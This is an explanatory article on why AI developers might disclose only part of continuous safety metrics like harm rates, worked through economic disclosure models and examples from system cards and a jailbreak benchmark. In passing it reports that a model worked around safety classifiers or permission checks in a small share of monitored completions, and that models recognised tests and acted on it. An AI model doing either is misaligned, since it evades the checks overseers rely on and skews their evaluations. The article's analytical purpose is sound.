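# Selective disclosure of continuous AI safety metrics by self-interested developers

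## What is a continuous safety metric, and what does it mean to disclose part of it?

A continuous safety metric is a measurement of an AI model's behaviour that can fall anywhere on a scale. A common one is the harm rate, which is the measured share of a model's outputs, on a stated set of prompts, that count as harmful, so a lower rate is safer. A developer that has measured its model's harm rate can publish the exact figure, something vaguer, or nothing. In most places the developer is free to choose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

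Selective disclosure means releasing some of the information one has and withholding the rest. Economists and accounting researchers have studied it for decades, typically in companies deciding what to tell investors about their earnings. Little of that work was about AI, so most of it applies to AI developers only by analogy.

### Where a harm rate comes from

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, publicly documented the whole process in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models whose weights anyone can download. To choose the test prompts, they ran about 12,000 candidates on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. They then favoured prompts that most models had handled safely, and two human reviewers picked 24 for each of 11 hazard categories, such as violent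 crime, hate and privacy, for a total of 264. The resulting rate therefore describes requests that some models had already answered unsafely, not ordinary traffic.

A group of AI models then graded every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and, separately, on whether it gave real help in carrying it out. An answer counted as harmful if it scored 2 on either question, though only the second question applied to privacy and sexual content. Across the eight models, 234 of 2,112 answers (11.08%) were harmful. When the team rewrote the same requests as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, the share rose to 18.65%.

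The grader's mistakes affect the count. On a sample of answers that humans had also labelled, the grader passed 16.4% of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. If it had flagged safe answers at that rate on the main test, even a model that never misbehaved would have had a measured harm rate of 37.9%, and any other model's would have been higher. Both of the benchmark's overall rates are far below that, so the grader must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers on the main test, presumably because the labelled sample held harder cases. The size of the difference is unclear. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, and put more weight on comparisons between models.

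A score also depends on which prompts happen to be on the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI evaluators, gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better. For small harm rates, the uncertainty is larger relative to the rate itself. Five harmful answers in 100 are compatible with an underlying rate of anything from about 2% to 11%, while 50 in 1,000 narrow the interval to about 4% to 6.5%. In the MLCommons results, the 1.56% rate for violent crime comes from three answers out of 192.

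A model that gives no harmful answer to 264 prompts could still have an underlying harmful-answer rate of about 1.1%. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives a similar warning about its own results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document it published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards. The card states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

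A harm rate also belongs to a set-up as much as to a model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, the company reports the share of harmful requests that the model handled harmlessly, over 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the programming interface, with no standing instructions, the share was 94.67%, give or take 0.73 points. On the consumer site claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to every conversation, it was 99.53%. Turned round, those are harm rates of about 5.3% and 0.5% for the same underlying model. Anthropic adds that it grades this test conservatively: many of the answers it marked as failures actively discouraged drug use but still contained procedural detail. (Choosing which test to report is a separate decision from choosing how much of one number to release.)

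Other safety findings have only two values. In the same document, Anthropic judges that its model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", meaning that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic is somewhat uncertain of this judgement, but the finding is still a yes or a no, which a developer can either disclose or withhold. With a harm rate, such as 4%, a developer has many more options. It can, for instance, publish the number only when it falls in a middle band, neither very good nor very bad, which is impossible with a two-valued finding.

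Developers can also reduce a scale to something close to a yes or no. Anthropic had a judge model score test transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had recognised the test and acted on it. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company then reported that 43% scored 6 or higher. That figure alone doesn't show whether the other 57% mostly scored 5 or mostly scored 1.

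### Ways to publish part of a number

An exact figure is the standard for judging vaguer disclosures. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At the other extreme, a developer reports no result.

A developer can also disclose part of a metric by giving a range, or a grade that stands for a range. MLCommons, for example, grades a model "Good" if its harm rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a fixed reference model. If the reference model's rate were 4%, a "Good" would cover every rate from 2% to 6%. An earlier round, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, published grades without naming the systems, so readers could learn that three had earned a "Very Good" but not which three.

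A "below x" statement gives an upper limit but no lower limit. For example, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% (one in 10,000) of the completions Anthropic monitored. The actual share could be far lower.

Verbal summaries leave the most room for interpretation. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", which gives a direction but no size. Anthropic writes in its summary of the Fable 5.1 tests that the model gives undesirable responses to harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. The harm rate reported later is 5.3%, against 2.9% to 3.7% for the four earlier models in the comparison, a difference some readers would describe more strongly.

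### Withholding for security

Evaluators also withhold working jailbreaks because they would help people misuse a model, and test sets because public ones end up in the training data of later models, which makes them worthless as tests. AAIMES Network recommends withholding both from the public and also calls this "selective disclosure". In economics, the phrase instead means that a sender withholds information because the audience would respond to it in a way the sender dislikes.

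In principle the two are easy to separate, because security reasons mostly apply to the details of a test and seldom to its overall result. An attacker learns very little from knowing that a model fails 5% of the time. Maple and colleagues therefore published overall grades for each named model but withheld the attack prompts, templates and code. They also withheld each model's results for each hazard, partly because they did not want to publish imprecise figures without margins of error. With 24 plain prompts per hazard, a single answer changes a model's baseline rate by about four percentage points. Authorised auditors can still see the full record.

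It is harder to tell why a developer is withholding information when the decision depends on the result. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI models, sorts information from biological safety tests into material for the public, material for trusted networks and material to keep private. High-level findings normally go to the public, but if a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, researchers may choose to publish only an overall risk level. There may be a good security case for this, but to outsiders it looks just like a company hiding a bad result, since in both cases the developer publishes only good results in detail. Confidential access helps to distinguish the two, because a developer that fears misuse can still show the full result to a regulator or an auditor, while one that fears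 the regulator's reaction would rather not.

### The developer, the audience and the average

Economic models of disclosure simplify the situation to two parties, a developer and an audience. The developer has measured the harm rate and decides what to release, as Anthropic does when it writes a system card. The audience is whoever acts on the report, whether customers, regulators, investors or rival developers. For example, it could be a hospital deciding whether to offer its patients a chatbot.

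Most of these models assume verifiable disclosure, meaning the developer may withhold its number or report it imprecisely but may not state a false one. A developer with a harm rate of 7% can say "below 10%" but cannot say "3%", because an auditor who reran the test would expose the lie. This is a demanding assumption for AI. It holds fairly well for a public benchmark on downloadable AI models, but much less well for an in-house test on secret prompts.

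Pooling means sending the same message, or staying silent, for several results, so that the audience can infer only their average. For example, a developer pools if it would say "below 5%" whether the harm rate was 1% or 4%. Commitment means that the developer binds itself to a reporting rule before it knows the result, for example by signing a contract to publish its next model's harm rate whatever it is. Without commitment, the developer sees the result before deciding what to report.

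A customer who is unsure of a model's harm rate can judge the model by the average of the possible rates, provided that each harmful answer does the same damage and the damage simply adds up. Suppose the customer expects 10,000 requests like those on the test and knows only that the harm rate is between 2% and 5%, with every value in between equally likely. The model would produce between 200 and 500 harmful answers, and 350 on average. A model with a known rate of 3.5% would also produce about 350, so the customer has no reason to treat the two models differently. The average is not enough when the damage does not simply add up. For instance, a regulator enforcing a legal limit of 4% would care about the chance that the true rate is above the limit, which here is one in three.

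Suppose, here and in all later calculations, that the harm rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 10%. This keeps the arithmetic easy because the average of any range is its midpoint. It is not an estimate of how real harm rates are distributed, although both of Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 fall within that range. In this example, a developer measures a harm rate of 3.4%.

| What the developer publishes | Rates still possible | Average the audience acts on |
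|---|---|---|
| "3.4%" | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| "Between 2% and 5%" | 2% to 5% | 3.5% |
| "Below 5%" | 0% to 5% | 2.5% |
| "Low" | whatever the audience thinks "low" covers | no fixed value |
| Nothing | 0% to 10% | 5%, if the audience reads nothing into the silence |

Taken at face value, "below 5%" makes the model look safer than it is. A careful audience will instead average only over the results for which this developer would have chosen that message. If the developer says "below 5%" only when it cannot say "below 4%", those results lie between 4% and 5%, and their average is 4.5%.

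A developer also can't improve the audience's belief on average by being vague. If it always reports either "below 5%" or "5% or more", an audience that knows this rule will estimate 2.5% half the time and 7.5% the other half, which averages to its original estimate of 5%. But vagueness can change which results leave the audience with a favourable belief, and that can benefit the developer a lot.

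The choice of what to disclose is worth a lot because the developer earns money when people accept the model, while other people bear much of the harm. The public interest is in decisions based on the real harm rate. Suppose a hospital will use the model as long as it expects a harm rate of at most 6%. If it sees no report and reads nothing into the silence, it expects 5% and uses the model. If the developer has in fact measured 8%, publishing that figure would lose the sale, and staying silent keeps it. Over 10,000 requests, the hospital then gets 800 harmful answers, when it would have accepted at most 600.

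The developer's and the hospital's interests do not always conflict. A stricter hospital, with a limit of 4%, would reject the model if the developer published nothing. A developer that had measured 3% would then want to publish, and the hospital would want to know the result. Their interests conflict when a result is bad enough to drive away a customer who would have accepted the model if the developer had stayed silent. How many results fall into this group depends on what the customer infers from silence.

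## Why does silence not always give a bad result away?

Under certain conditions, a customer who sees no published harm rate can only conclude that the developer's result was as bad as possible. Economists call this argument unravelling, because staying silent stops benefiting developers with the best results, then those with the next best, and so on.

### How unravelling works

An audience that reads nothing into silence expects a harm rate of 5% from a silent developer. Any developer with a rate below 5% looks better if it publishes, so it does. The developers that remain silent have rates between 5% and 10%, with an average of 7.5%. A developer at 6%, which preferred to be taken for 5%, is now taken for 7.5% and would rather publish. Once every developer below 7.5% has published, the audience expects 8.75% from a silent developer, and in later rounds 9.4% and then 9.7%. Each round halves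 the remaining distance to 10%. Eventually the audience takes silence to mean 10%, and only a developer with exactly that rate has nothing to gain from publishing.

Customers can work out where these rounds end without living through them, by thinking about what the developer wants. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", the buyer should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". A box with no label is probably empty. By the same reasoning, a careful audience takes "below 5%" to mean 5%, provided that the developer could have stated any lower limit that was true.

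The logic rules out any message that developers with different results would both send. If developers with results of 3% and 6% both said "below 7%", the audience would expect something in between, and the developer with 3% would do better to publish its exact result.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. In another stable outcome, the buyer ignores all reports, so the salesman never makes an informative one. Milgrom set this outcome aside as unnatural because a sensible buyer would not ignore a precise report that was certain to be true.

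### What the argument assumes

Unravelling needs all of the following:

- The developer cannot state a false number, and the audience can check the number at no cost.
- Publishing costs the developer nothing.
- The audience knows that the developer has the number. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".
- The developer gains from every fall in the harm rate that the audience expects.
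- The audience thinks through the developer's motives, and the developer expects it to.

The fourth assumption can fail when there is only one customer. For example, the only customer might be the hospital that uses a model as long as it expects a harm rate of at most 6%. If it expects a rate of 5% when a developer publishes nothing, it uses the model anyway, so no developer gains by publishing and the process never starts. When there are many customers with different limits, a lower expected rate always attracts a few more of them, and the argument works again. The calculations below assume many such customers, with each additional percentage point of expected harm reducing the developer's payoff by the same amount.

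Grossman also considered sellers who cannot prove their product's quality, which is closer to the case of a developer that tests its model in-house on secret prompts. Such a seller can promise to compensate the buyer if the product fails. Here too, even a low-quality seller offers full compensation, because anything less makes buyers suspect a bad product. An AI developer could in principle pay its customers for each harmful answer. However, Grossman's basic proof assumes that buyers can't affect whether the product fails, and chatbot users can, for instance by jailbreaking the model.

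### When the developer may not have run the test

If the audience isn't sure that a developer has a result, it can't be sure that a silent developer is hiding one. Dye (1985) built the standard model of this situation, and Jung and Kwon (1988) worked out what investors should infer from silence. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives the resulting formula, in which the audience averages over the firms that have nothing to report and the firms that are hiding something, weighted by how common each is.

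Suppose the audience thinks there is a 75% chance that the developer ran the test. Of 100 such developers, 25 have no result, and their models average 5%. The other 75 know their rates and publish if the rate is below some cut-off, t. The number that hide a result is then 7.5 × (10 − t), and their average rate is (10 + t)/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between publishing t and staying silent, so t has to equal the average over everyone who is silent:

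t = [25 × 5 + 7.5(10 − t) × (10 + t)/2] ÷ [25 + 7.5(10 − t)]

The solution is t = 6.67. A third of the 75 tested developers have rates above that, so these 25 hide their results, which average 8.33%. The 25 untested developers average 5%, so the average across all silent developers is 6.67%. Unravelling begins but soon stops, as the rate the audience infers from silence rises from 5% to 6.5%, then to 6.66%, and hardly changes after that.

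More generally, if p is the chance that the developer ran the test, the cut-off is 10 × (1 − √(1 − p)) ÷ p.

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Cut-off, which is also how the audience reads silence | Share of tested developers that hide their result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9% | 41% |
| 75% | 6.7% | 33% |
| 90% | 7.6% | 24% |
| 99% | 9.1% | 9% |
| 100% | 10% | none |

Even when the audience is 99% sure that a test took place, about one in eleven tested developers can hide a bad result.

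The audience's estimate for silent developers is correct on average but wrong for almost every individual developer. With a 75% chance of testing, the audience expects 6.67% from a silent developer, so a hospital with a limit of 7% would accept the model even if the developer had measured 9%. Developers that never ran the test also lose out, because the audience expects 6.67% from them instead of 5%. They would like to prove that they have no result, but that is hard.

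The calculation also assumes that untested models are no worse than tested ones. If developers that skip tests are generally careless, silence looks worse and fewer developers can use it to hide a bad result. For example, if untested models averaged 8%, the cut-off would rise from 6.7% to about 8.4%.

This applies to AI because readers may not know whether a developer ran a particular test, even though nobody doubts that the large developers test their models. Anthropic's two harm rates for Claude Fable 5.1 came from two set-ups, the programming interface and the consumer site. If Anthropic had published only one rate, readers could not have known whether the other existed.

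### When publishing has a cost

In Verrecchia's 1983 model, everyone knows that the firm has the number, but publishing it is costly. Bertomeu and colleagues mainly mean that competitors, regulators or others could use the information against the firm, though the cost could also be an auditor's fee. For an AI developer, the cost might be the risk that a plaintiff later quotes the published rate in court.

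Suppose publishing hurts the developer as much as one extra percentage point of expected harm. A developer that publishes 4% is then as well off as a silent one whose audience expects 5%. If developers hide only rates above t%, the audience expects a silent developer's rate to be the average of those between t% and 10%, which is (10 + t)/2. A developer at the cut-off is indifferent when t + 1 = (10 + t)/2, which gives t = 8. Developers therefore publish rates below 8%, and the audience expects a rate of 9% from those that stay silent.

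Some developers now stay silent even though silence makes them look worse than they are. A developer with a rate of 8.5% is taken to have a rate of 9% if it stays silent, but publishing would leave it as badly off as being taken to have a rate of 9.5%. Each point of publishing cost lowers the cut-off by two points, so at a cost of five points nobody publishes.

The two obstacles can occur together. With a 75% chance of testing and a cost of one point, the cut-off drops to about 5.6%.

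| Situation | Rates that developers publish | How the audience reads silence |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | all | 10% |
| 75% chance that the developer ran the test | below 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Publishing costs one point | below 8% | 9% |
| Both | below 5.6% | 6.6% |

In all of these cases, developers hide only their bad results. A developer gains the same from silence whatever rate it measured, but it gains more from publishing a lower rate. If publishing is better than silence at 5%, it must be even better at 1%. So neither model can explain why a developer would publish only middling results and keep its best ones private.

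Companies' disclosures to investors broadly fit the idea that unravelling is only partial. Bertomeu and colleagues cite a sample of American firms from 2004 to 2015 in which managers published annual forecasts 54% of the time. The evidence that the cost of disclosure is the reason is weaker, because studies have not consistently found that firms with more to lose from disclosure disclose less.

### Do people treat silence as bad news?

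So far we have assumed that the audience draws the right conclusion from whatever it sees. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption with a simple laboratory game. One participant, the sender, chose whether to disclose private information, and another, the receiver, then had to act. The researchers also asked participants for their beliefs.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. This suggests that senders withheld information because they correctly expected receivers not to be sceptical enough.

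Even a minority of trusting readers substantially lowers the cut-off above which developers stay silent. In the earlier case, publishing is free and everyone knows that the test took place. If a quarter of the audience reads silence as 5% and the rest reason correctly, a silent developer at the cut-off t gets an average reading of 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × (10 + t)/2. Setting this equal to t gives a cut-off of 8%. If half of the audience is trusting, the cut-off is 6.7%.

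These happen to be the same cut-offs as in the two earlier models, so an outsider who sees only which results developers disclose can't tell why they withhold the others. In the earlier models the audience is right about silent developers on average, but here the trusting quarter of the audience expects 5% from AI models that average 9%.

Many people in the laboratory seemed to need experience of the seller, whereas Grossman claimed that buyers need none. It is unclear how far this finding applies to AI, where regulators and large investors can presumably be more suspicious than a student choosing a chatbot. But a customer who accepts a model without a disclosed harm rate may never learn that rate, and so may get little of the feedback they would need to become sceptical.

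Feedback may not be enough either. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied how 330 online participants chose among AI systems of hidden quality. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

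Three groups of 50 saw only the systems' names. Another three groups of 50 also saw an accuracy label, which was high for all the good systems and a third of the bad ones. A final group of 30 saw ten systems, nine of them bad, with a second label for data quality that let them identify the good one with certainty.

Participants with no labels learned little about how common bad systems were, even though they found out after each decision whether it had been correct. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates did not improve significantly over time. Across the groups with no label or one label, participants delegated less when more systems were bad, but the drop was too small. They delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. With nine bad systems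 and no label, a randomly chosen system was right only 22.5% of the time, while earlier studies suggest that people working alone are right 50% to 60% of the time on these tasks.

The accuracy label did not change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. With the label, they earned 36 more coins per ten decisions when three systems were bad, equivalent to about 1.2 more correct answers, and 24 more coins when six were bad. When nine were bad, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. The small gain makes sense because a system with a high label was good only one time in four, compared with seven times in eight when three were bad.

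Full information was worth 91 coins per ten decisions compared with none. People who had it could pick out a system that was right 90% of the time, but they still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI as possible reasons.

In this experiment the researchers, not sellers, decided what to disclose, and they applied the same rule to all ten systems, so a missing label was not a sign of poor quality. The study therefore tests how people use partial information about AI and how much they learn from experience, but not whether they infer a bad result when a seller chooses to stay silent. The evidence here on that question comes from the earlier laboratory game.

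### When the audience misreads what the developer publishes

Although people who misread silence make bad results easier to hide, people who misread a published number can lead more firms to disclose, according to a 2026 theory by Bertomeu and colleagues. They start from Verrecchia's model of costly disclosure but assume that investors see the firm's information with a random error, which the firm can't predict when it decides whether to disclose. Investors know that only firms above some cut-off disclose, so they judge an unclear report partly by the average disclosing firm. This makes the worst disclosing firms look better than they are, which gives slightly worse firms a reason to disclose too.

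A simplified version of this works in the running example. Suppose that publishing again costs one point, and that a fifth of the audience notices only that the developer has published something, not the number. Those readers expect the average of all published rates, which is t/2 when the cut-off is t. If every developer up to 10% publishes, most readers see that the one at 10% has a rate of 10%, while the rest assume 5%, so the average estimate is 9%. Adding the cost brings this to 10%, the same rate the audience would infer from its silence. One inattentive reader in five is therefore just enough to raise the cut-off from 8% to 10%, so that all results are published even though publishing is costly.

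The effect also appears when the audience is unsure whether the developer ran the test. Bertomeu and colleagues show that, in this case, more noise always leads to more disclosure. If there is a 75% chance that the developer ran the test, and a fifth of readers are again inattentive, the cut-off rises from 6.7% to about 7.4%.

Their main model assumes that firm values follow a bell curve, with no limit to how bad a firm can be. Up to a certain cost of disclosure, every firm discloses. Above it, there are two stable outcomes, depending on what investors expect. In one, investors expect little disclosure, so silence does little damage and a higher cost reduces disclosure. In the other, they expect nearly every firm to disclose, so they assume a silent firm is terrible, and all but the worst firms pay to disclose. A higher cost then goes with more disclosure, because firms will pay it only if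 silence is more damaging, which requires the silent group to be worse and therefore smaller. This could explain why studies of real firms find no consistent link between cost and disclosure.

The second outcome matters less for harm rates, which have a worst possible value. That limits the damage silence can do, and Bertomeu and colleagues find that a high enough cost stops disclosure altogether. The simplified example above has only one outcome at any given cost.

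When reports are noisy, more firms can disclose without the audience becoming better informed. If investors can't observe how noisy a firm's reports are, the firm gains by making them as noisy as possible, because it does better when investors can't tell it from the other firms that disclose. Bertomeu and colleagues analyze the extreme case, a certificate that shows only that the firm bought it. When the certifier sets the price, about 86% of firms buy one even in the outcome where firms spend the least on certificates overall, because not having one would look worse. In the running example, if no reader could make out any of the numbers, every developer would publish at any cost below five points, and the audience would still expect 5% from each.

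## When does a developer that already knows its number publish only a middle band?

In the models so far, developers hide only bad results, because they always gain when the audience expects a lower harm rate. A developer that would rather look moderately safe than extremely safe may instead publish only results close to the impression it wants to give, and hide both better and worse ones.

### A developer with a target

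In *A Model of Voluntary Managerial Disclosure*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2018) study a manager who may have news about a firm's value and an investor who sets the share price. As in Dye's model, the investor doesn't know whether the manager has any news. But here the manager has a preferred share price, which may depend on the firm's true value, and dislikes a price above it as much as one equally far below it.

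Their main result applies when the manager's preferred price rises less than half as much as the investor's as the firm's true value increases. There is then an equilibrium (an outcome in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone) where the manager publishes one unbroken range of values and hides the rest. If the two also agree on the price at some true value, the range usually surrounds that value, and both very good and very bad news stay hidden.

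In the running example, suppose the developer wants its audience to expect a harm rate of 4%, and its loss is the squared distance between 4% and the rate the audience actually expects. As before, the audience thinks there is a 75% chance that the developer ran the test.

Suppose the audience reads silence as d points above the target, or 4 + d. The developer publishes if its result is closer to 4% than that, so it publishes everything between 4 − d and 4 + d. Of 100 developers, 15d then publish, and their rates average 4%. Since all 100 average 5%, the average for the silent ones is:

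4 + d = (500 − 60d) ÷ (100 − 15d)

This gives d = 1.23. The equation has another solution, 5.4, but it would put the bottom of the band below 0%. The developer publishes its rate only if it is between about 2.8% and 5.2%, and the audience takes silence to mean a rate of 5.2%.

A developer that measured 1% would miss its target by three points if it published, but by only 1.2 points if it stayed silent. One that measured 9% would miss by five points if it published, and also by 1.2 if it stayed silent. About 18 of the 75 tested developers publish. Another 21 hide rates below the band, and 36 hide rates above it.

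Silence is now much harder to act on, because a silent developer may have an excellent result, have a terrible one, or not have run the test. A hospital that accepts an expected harm rate of up to 6% would accept every silent developer, although almost half of them have rates above 6%.

The band only appears if the target is fairly close to the average of all models, which is 5% in this example.

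| Rate the developer wants the audience to expect | Rates it publishes | How the audience reads silence |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% or lower | below 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3.5% | 1.2% to 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4% | 2.8% to 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 4.5% | 4.0% to 5.0% | 5.0% |

A developer with a target of 2% follows the ordinary cut-off rule. If it measures 0%, publishing leaves it 2 percentage points from its target, while staying silent would leave it 4.7 points away. So a mild dislike of perfect scores isn't enough to make a developer hide them.

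This assumes that looking too safe hurts as much as looking too risky. If losses grow in proportion to the distance from the target, a developer with a 2% target would abandon the cut-off rule only if each percentage point of looking too safe hurt more than 2.3 times as much as each percentage point of looking too risky.

### When the target moves with the true rate

A developer may care about its true harm rate as well as its image. For example, if the true rate is 8%, the developer may not want customers to expect 4%, because they will find out and sue. The rate it wants customers to expect then rises with the true rate.

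The speed of that rise matters because the cutoff between publishing and silence moves with the true rate. Publishing is better than silence when the target is closer to the true rate than to the rate the audience infers from silence, so the cutoff is the midpoint between those two rates. When the true rate rises by one point, the midpoint rises by half a point.

If the target rises more slowly than the midpoint, the midpoint is above the target at high rates, so the developer hides very bad results. At low rates the midpoint is below the target, so the developer hides very good results too. If the target rises faster than the midpoint, the developer publishes results at the extremes instead.

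If the target is 4% when the true rate is 4%, and moves by 0.1 points for each point of the true rate, the band widens slightly, to between 2.3% and 5.3%. If the target instead moves by 0.2 points, the developer again publishes every rate below 6.7%. As long as the target moves by less than half a point for each point of the true rate, the published rates form a single range, but that range can extend down to 0%, leaving no good results hidden.

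Suppose the developer's target moves one-for-one with its true rate, so that it always wants to look exactly one percentage point safer than it is. It then hides rates between 5.6% and 7.6% and publishes all others, and the audience takes silence to mean 5.6%. A developer at 6.5% stays silent because 5.6% is close to its target of 5.5%. A developer at 9% has a target of 8%, so it publishes, because the true rate is one point from that target and 5.6% is 2.4 points away.

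Hummel and colleagues think the evidence on company forecasts fits this second pattern better. They cite three studies that suggest firms are more likely to disclose extremely bad news than moderately bad news, though none formally tested the prediction. Managers have reason to keep the share price near the firm's true value because shareholders may sue after a sudden fall. Warren Buffett also told his shareholders in 1988 that significant overvaluation bothered him as much as undervaluation.

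AI developers may not feel the same pressure. A company's next earnings report shows whether its forecast was right, but customers may never learn a model's harm rate on a private test. A developer that expects nobody to find out the true rate has less reason to base its target on it.

### When everyone knows that the test took place

If the audience is certain that the developer has a result, full disclosure becomes an equilibrium again. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, shows that this holds for a wide range of preferences as long as the possible results have limits, as harm rates do. The audience has to interpret each vague message in a way that leaves the developer nothing to gain by sending it. In the running example with a target of 4%, the audience reads silence as 10% and "below 5%" as 0%, because, of the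 rates below 5%, a developer that wants to look like 4% has the most reason to hide 0%.

But full disclosure isn't the only equilibrium. A band from about 2.6% to 5.4% also works, with silence read as 5.4%. Unravelling starts as usual: if the audience reads silence as 5%, developers between 3% and 5% publish. The rest average 5.25%, so a few more publish, but the process soon stops. The silent group still includes the very best developers, and they hold its average down. (A wider band, from 0.4% to 7.6%, also meets the conditions, but any small change in how the audience reads silence would lead away from it.)

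The audience prefers full disclosure, but the developer prefers the equilibrium with the narrower band. In the example, the developer's average loss is 9.3 under full disclosure and 1.6 with the narrower band. Hummel and colleagues point out that a developer can always publish, so it stays silent only when it prefers silence. The theory does not determine which equilibrium will occur.

Several equilibria can also exist when the audience is unsure whether the developer has a test result. In one example, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere from −50 to 50, the sender has a 50% chance of knowing it, and the sender's preferred action moves by 0.45 for each unit of the true value. In one equilibrium the sender publishes any value from −2.58 to 29.54, about a third of the range, and in another it publishes only values from −0.05 to 4.20, about 4%. Knowing exactly what a developer wants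 may therefore not be enough to predict how much it will publish.

### Why a range may serve the developer better

So far the developer has chosen between an exact figure and silence, but it can do better if it can also publish ranges. Hummel and colleagues show that a manager with a slow-moving target can replace exact figures with a range around the point where the manager and the investor agree. In the running example, a developer whose rate is anywhere between 3% and 5% could publish only that range. The audience would then expect 4%, which is what the developer wants.

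The range can be much wider. Suppose every developer with a rate below 8% says only "below 8%". The average of those rates is 4%, so all of them hit their target. Developers above 8% can't truthfully say this and stay silent along with the untested ones, so the audience expects a silent developer's rate to be 6.5%. This is also an equilibrium if the audience assumes the worst when a developer above 8% makes any other vague statement.

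A fixed target therefore explains vague reports better than it explains why a developer would publish exact figures only in a middle band. That pattern is more likely if developers can't report ranges, for instance because an outside tester certifies only exact scores.

### Why would a developer not want to look as safe as possible?

One reason to withhold an excellent harm rate is that customers may suspect over-refusal, meaning that the model also refuses harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has a harm rate of 0% but is useless to customers. The worry is plausible, but a developer can address it by also publishing the share of harmless requests that its model refuses. A low share would show that the excellent harm rate isn't due to over-refusal.

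Another reason to withhold a very good result is that it may become the standard. If a developer publishes 0.5%, a regulator may require that rate from its next model, or customers may complain when the next model scores 1%. People sometimes try to lower expectations for their own benefit. Hummel and colleagues cite a study in which chief executives who were about to receive stock options were more likely to release bad news early than good news. Such options are worth more if the share price is low on the day they are granted. For AI, this reason is strongest when a regulator is about to set a limit, and weaker when the developer is competing for customers.

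A developer may also fear that nobody will believe a very low figure. This worry doesn't fit the model well, because the model assumes that the audience can check the number. Without that assumption, the audience may suspect an easy test or a grader that misses harmful answers. But the developer still wants to look as safe as possible, so it would withhold a rate of 0.2% only if a doubtful audience would infer a higher rate from the published figure than from silence.

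Finally, a developer can advertise its model's capability by disclosing its dangers. The technology outlet LeiTech argues that AI companies now use the risks of their models as proof of technical strength. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". However, this incentive mostly applies to disclosures about what a model is able to do. A developer can boast that its model finds software flaws without wanting customers to think that it often gives harmful answers.

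The ordinary motive seems stronger for measures of safeguards. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. None of the four reasons seems likely to make a developer want to look nearly average, as the band in the running example requires. The moving standard is probably the best of the four, but its danger comes from one reader, such as a regulator, while other readers still reward a lower rate.

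### When two audiences read the same report

Wagenhofer (1990) modelled this kind of conflict, and Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, restates the model in full. A firm wants investors to think highly of it, but an opponent, such as a competitor, also reads what it publishes. If the opponent believes the firm's value is above a threshold, it takes an action that hurts the firm. Everyone knows the firm has the information, and publishing costs nothing in itself.

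Full disclosure is always an equilibrium in this model. Sometimes there is another, in which the firm hides bad news and news just good enough to provoke the opponent. The firm may still publish outstanding news despite the opponent's reaction. If it instead hides all news good enough to provoke the opponent, it publishes only a middle band.

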